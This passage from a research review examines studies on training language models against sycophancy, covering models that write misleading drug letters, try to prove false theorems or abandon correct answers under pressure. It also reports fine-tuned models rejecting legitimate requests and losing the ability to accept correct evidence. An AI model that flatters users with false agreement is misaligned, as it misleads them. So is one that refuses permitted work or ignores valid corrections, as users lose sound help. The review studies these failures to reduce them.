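Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, applied the idea to medicine. They asked five general models to write a letter warning people about new side effects of a brand-name drug and telling them to take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so a model that writes the letter is deferring to a false claim that they differ. The models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly, but three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B did so for 47.

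Hints in the prompt helped the larger models. When told that they could reject the request and should first recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of requests and gave the correct reason. Chen and colleagues then used GPT models' answers to the hinted prompts as training data, but removed the hints from the prompts. They used 50 drug pairs, substituted the names in both directions, and had three models answer each prompt, which produced 300 examples. They fine-tuned the two smaller models on these examples and tested both on cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

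| Model | Rejected before | Rejected after | Rejected with the correct reason, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The results were similar for singers, for writers and their pseudonyms, and for places with two names. Scores on ten general and biomedical tests barely changed. What the model learned evidently applied across subjects, though each test request contained the same kind of mistake, treating two names for one thing as two things.

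The fine-tuned models also rejected some legitimate requests. Chen and colleagues wrote 20 such requests, including ten based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance because the models explained their rejections. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be from about 11% to 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% to 61% for Llama3-8B, but even the lower rates would be a nuisance in a hospital. All 300 training examples ended in a rejection, so the models had no examples of when to comply.

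### False theorems

Training models to disagree has been much harder in mathematics. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a false statement. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model tried to prove the statement without noticing the flaw, which again is deference to a claim. Qwen3-4B did this on 55.5% of the problems.

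To train it, Petrov and colleagues took roughly 15,000 other problems, altered about half to contain false statements, and had Qwen3-4B answer them all. They kept about 13,000 replies that either exposed the false statement and restored the true one or attempted an unaltered problem. From these they drew a training set in which 90% of the examples dealt with false statements. Sycophancy fell only to 50.9%, and even this drop may be due to chance. Both versions of the model faced the same problems, so by the formula for paired tests given earlier, the drop is statistically clear only if fewer than about 28% of the verdicts changed in either direction. The researchers found negligible improvement when false statements made up less than 80% of the training data.

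Telling the model to check whether the problem was provable worked better, reducing sycophancy to 43.7% without any training. Combining a warning about sycophancy with repeated self-checking reduced it to 32.1%.

The drug models already contained the fact they needed and only had to use it, while Qwen3-4B often had to solve a hard problem to detect that the statement was false. Among the proof problems, it accepted 67.0% of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original and 43.8% when it could. Lack of ability therefore explains some of the failures, but far from all of them.

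The source of the training answers may matter too. Chen and colleagues' smaller models learned mostly from stronger models' answers, while Qwen3-4B learned from its own best replies. Training on familiar text changes a model little, which helps in replay but is a drawback when teaching it to disagree. Results for a medical model will probably be like those for drug names when the user's mistake contradicts a well-known fact, and closer to those for theorems when spotting the mistake takes a difficult diagnosis.

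### Confidence, abstention and refusal

Training a model to report its confidence also works best close to the training data. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. The target confidence was how often answers with that much agreement were right. After training, calibration error on new questions from the same fields fell from 41–75% to 4–8%.

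The gains were smaller elsewhere, and they depended on the model's training task. One version was trained to give a numerical confidence for a single answer, another to say which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and a third to do both. The table shows the calibration error of their numerical confidence on subjects outside the training data.

| Test | Before | Single answers | Comparisons | Both |
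|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 23% | 18% | 27% | 15% |
| Law | 33% | 20% | 27% | 15% |
| TruthfulQA | 10% | 18% | 13% | 13% |

Training the model to rate its confidence in single answers made its calibration worse on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and didn't make it better at comparing its confidence between questions. If confidence training doesn't reliably carry over to a different question format, there is little reason to assume it will carry over to arguments with users.

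Abstention can depend even more closely on training conditions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for saying that it didn't know and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its average reward for answering is also $p$, so abstaining is better only when $p$ is below 0.1. Qwen3-4B trained this way recognised at least 74% of unanswerable maths problems, up from 5.5%. On trivia questions, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% or less, and its right answers increased.

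The researchers then tested whether a model would abstain without being told it could. Only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. If the model never abstained on training prompts without the instruction, reinforcement learning had no abstentions to reward on those prompts. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using SFT to supply answers that the smaller models would rarely have written without hints.

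Less sycophancy doesn't guarantee more refusal either. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, fine-tuned three models on sycophantic replies. In some runs, they kept an internal feature linked to sycophancy artificially active throughout training, so that the weights had less of the behaviour to learn, then switched it off. In the largest model, this reduced excessive flattery and validation by 62.0% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of plainly worded harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, and in the smallest model they fell. Refusals improved more clearly when the user also urged the model to comply, rising by 41.1% in the largest model.

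### When the user is right

In all of this training, the user is mistaken. In the earlier example of the two cold remedies, the assistant was right and should keep its answer when the user objects. But if it overlooks an ingredient and says the combination is safe, it should change its answer at once when the user points out that both labels list acetaminophen. A model trained only to resist mistaken objections may learn to stand by whatever it said, which in this case could lead to an overdose.

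In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such conversations, the model's first answer is right in 700. Users mistakenly object to all of those answers and correctly object to the other 300.

| | Before training | Never changes its answer | Weighs the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped | 210 | 0 | 70 |
| Capitulation rate | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 180 | 0 | 165 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 0% | 55% |
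| Right at the end | 670 | 700 | 795 |

The model that never changes its answer has the lowest capitulation rate of the three, but it ends with 95 fewer right answers than the model that weighs the objection. Subtracting the capitulation rate from the correction rate gives the three models scores of 30, 0 and 45 points. A model that always changes its answer would also score zero, so a model can't score well by always keeping its answer or always changing it.

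When a user objects, models fairly often change a wrong answer to a right one. *PARROT* summarises an earlier benchmark, SycEval, in which models gave way to objections on maths and medical questions in nearly 58% of cases. More of these changes were from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates in four open models. To test capitulation, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. To test correction, the researchers showed the model a note with evidence for the right answer. They then used DPO to train each model either to resist pressure or to do that and also accept evidence. The changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, were:

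| Questions | Capitulation, resistance only | Correction, resistance only | Capitulation, both | Correction, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| True-or-false claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Using DPO to train only for resistance reduced capitulation in 12 of the 16 model and question set combinations, but in nine of those the model also became worse at using evidence in at least one test. SFT produced a similar pattern. The four failures all came from Qwen3-8B, which was the firmest model before training and capitulated more after DPO on every question set, so training a firm model to resist can make it less firm.

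The largest loss in correction, on true-or-false claims, probably overstates the damage. With only two possible answers, a model that changes its answer after any message will correct all its mistakes, whatever the evidence. Before training, Llama came close to doing this. It dropped 91% of its right answers when pressed without evidence and corrected 80% of its wrong ones when shown evidence, so many of the corrections it lost may not have depended on the evidence. Showing it an irrelevant note would have helped test this.

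A reflex is a less convincing explanation for the results on the maths problems, which had five options. The correction rate on these problems fell by 18.3 points when the worked solution came as a reference note and by 53.2 points when the user presented the same solution as their own view. This difference matters for specialist models because their users, such as a doctor with a new test result, often hold the evidence themselves.

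Ma and colleagues suggest that giving way to pressure and using evidence are hard to separate because they share parts of the model. For common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in giving way were also among the 50 most involved in using evidence. Pressure and evidence also shifted the model's internal state in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. However, the researchers measured both shifts relative to a conversation with no second message. If receiving any second message causes a shift, that would make the two look more alike. Using a conversation with a neutral reply as the baseline would remove this effect.

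Overcorrection can also occur without training. In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), telling models not to be sycophantic made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user, but made Llama more sycophantic. Lee cites a finding that steering a model's internal states against sycophancy also makes it less likely to agree with users who are right.

### Training on both kinds of objection

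Adding examples in which the user is right reduces the damage to a model's ability to accept correction. In Ma and colleagues' study, training on both kinds of example left Llama-3.1 firmer and more responsive to evidence on three of the four sets of questions. On the true-or-false claims, it kept most of the gain in firmness without losing any ability to correct itself. The mixed training was less reliable in the other models, and Qwen3-8B improved on both measures on only one set. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had already reported that training only on resistance destroyed the models' ability to accept correct persuasion, training only on acceptance weakened their resistance, and a balanced mixture gave the best overall accuracy.

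Reinforcement learning can reward resistance to pressure separately from use of evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) argue that a single score does not distinguish a model that yields to pressure from one that ignores the evidence it is given. They split the reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure, use of the supplied context and factual correctness. Sycophancy fell by up to 17 points on questions that hinted at an answer, a form of pressure not used in training.

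More training may not be necessary. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method in which the model identifies which words in a prompt are pressure and which are evidence. The method then reduces the model's attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the evidence. Averaged over five models, it reduced agreement with pressure by 18.8 points. When a false claim and contrary evidence appeared together, the average rate of justified changes was 5.5 points higher than with the best competing method. Resisting pressure and using evidence can evidently improve together, even though they may share parts of the model.

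These studies used general models. *TD-DPO* (2026) is closer to this report's question because it fine-tuned a model on autism therapy dialogues and then trained it against sycophancy. In each preference pair, the better reply handles a child's wrong answer properly, and the worse reply changes a few words to make it unacceptable. Across three test settings, ordinary DPO produced non-sycophantic replies 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 88% to 92% for the new method. The scoring classifies replies only as non-sycophantic or as one of two kinds of sycophantic, so it would not penalize a therapist model for wrongly correcting a child.
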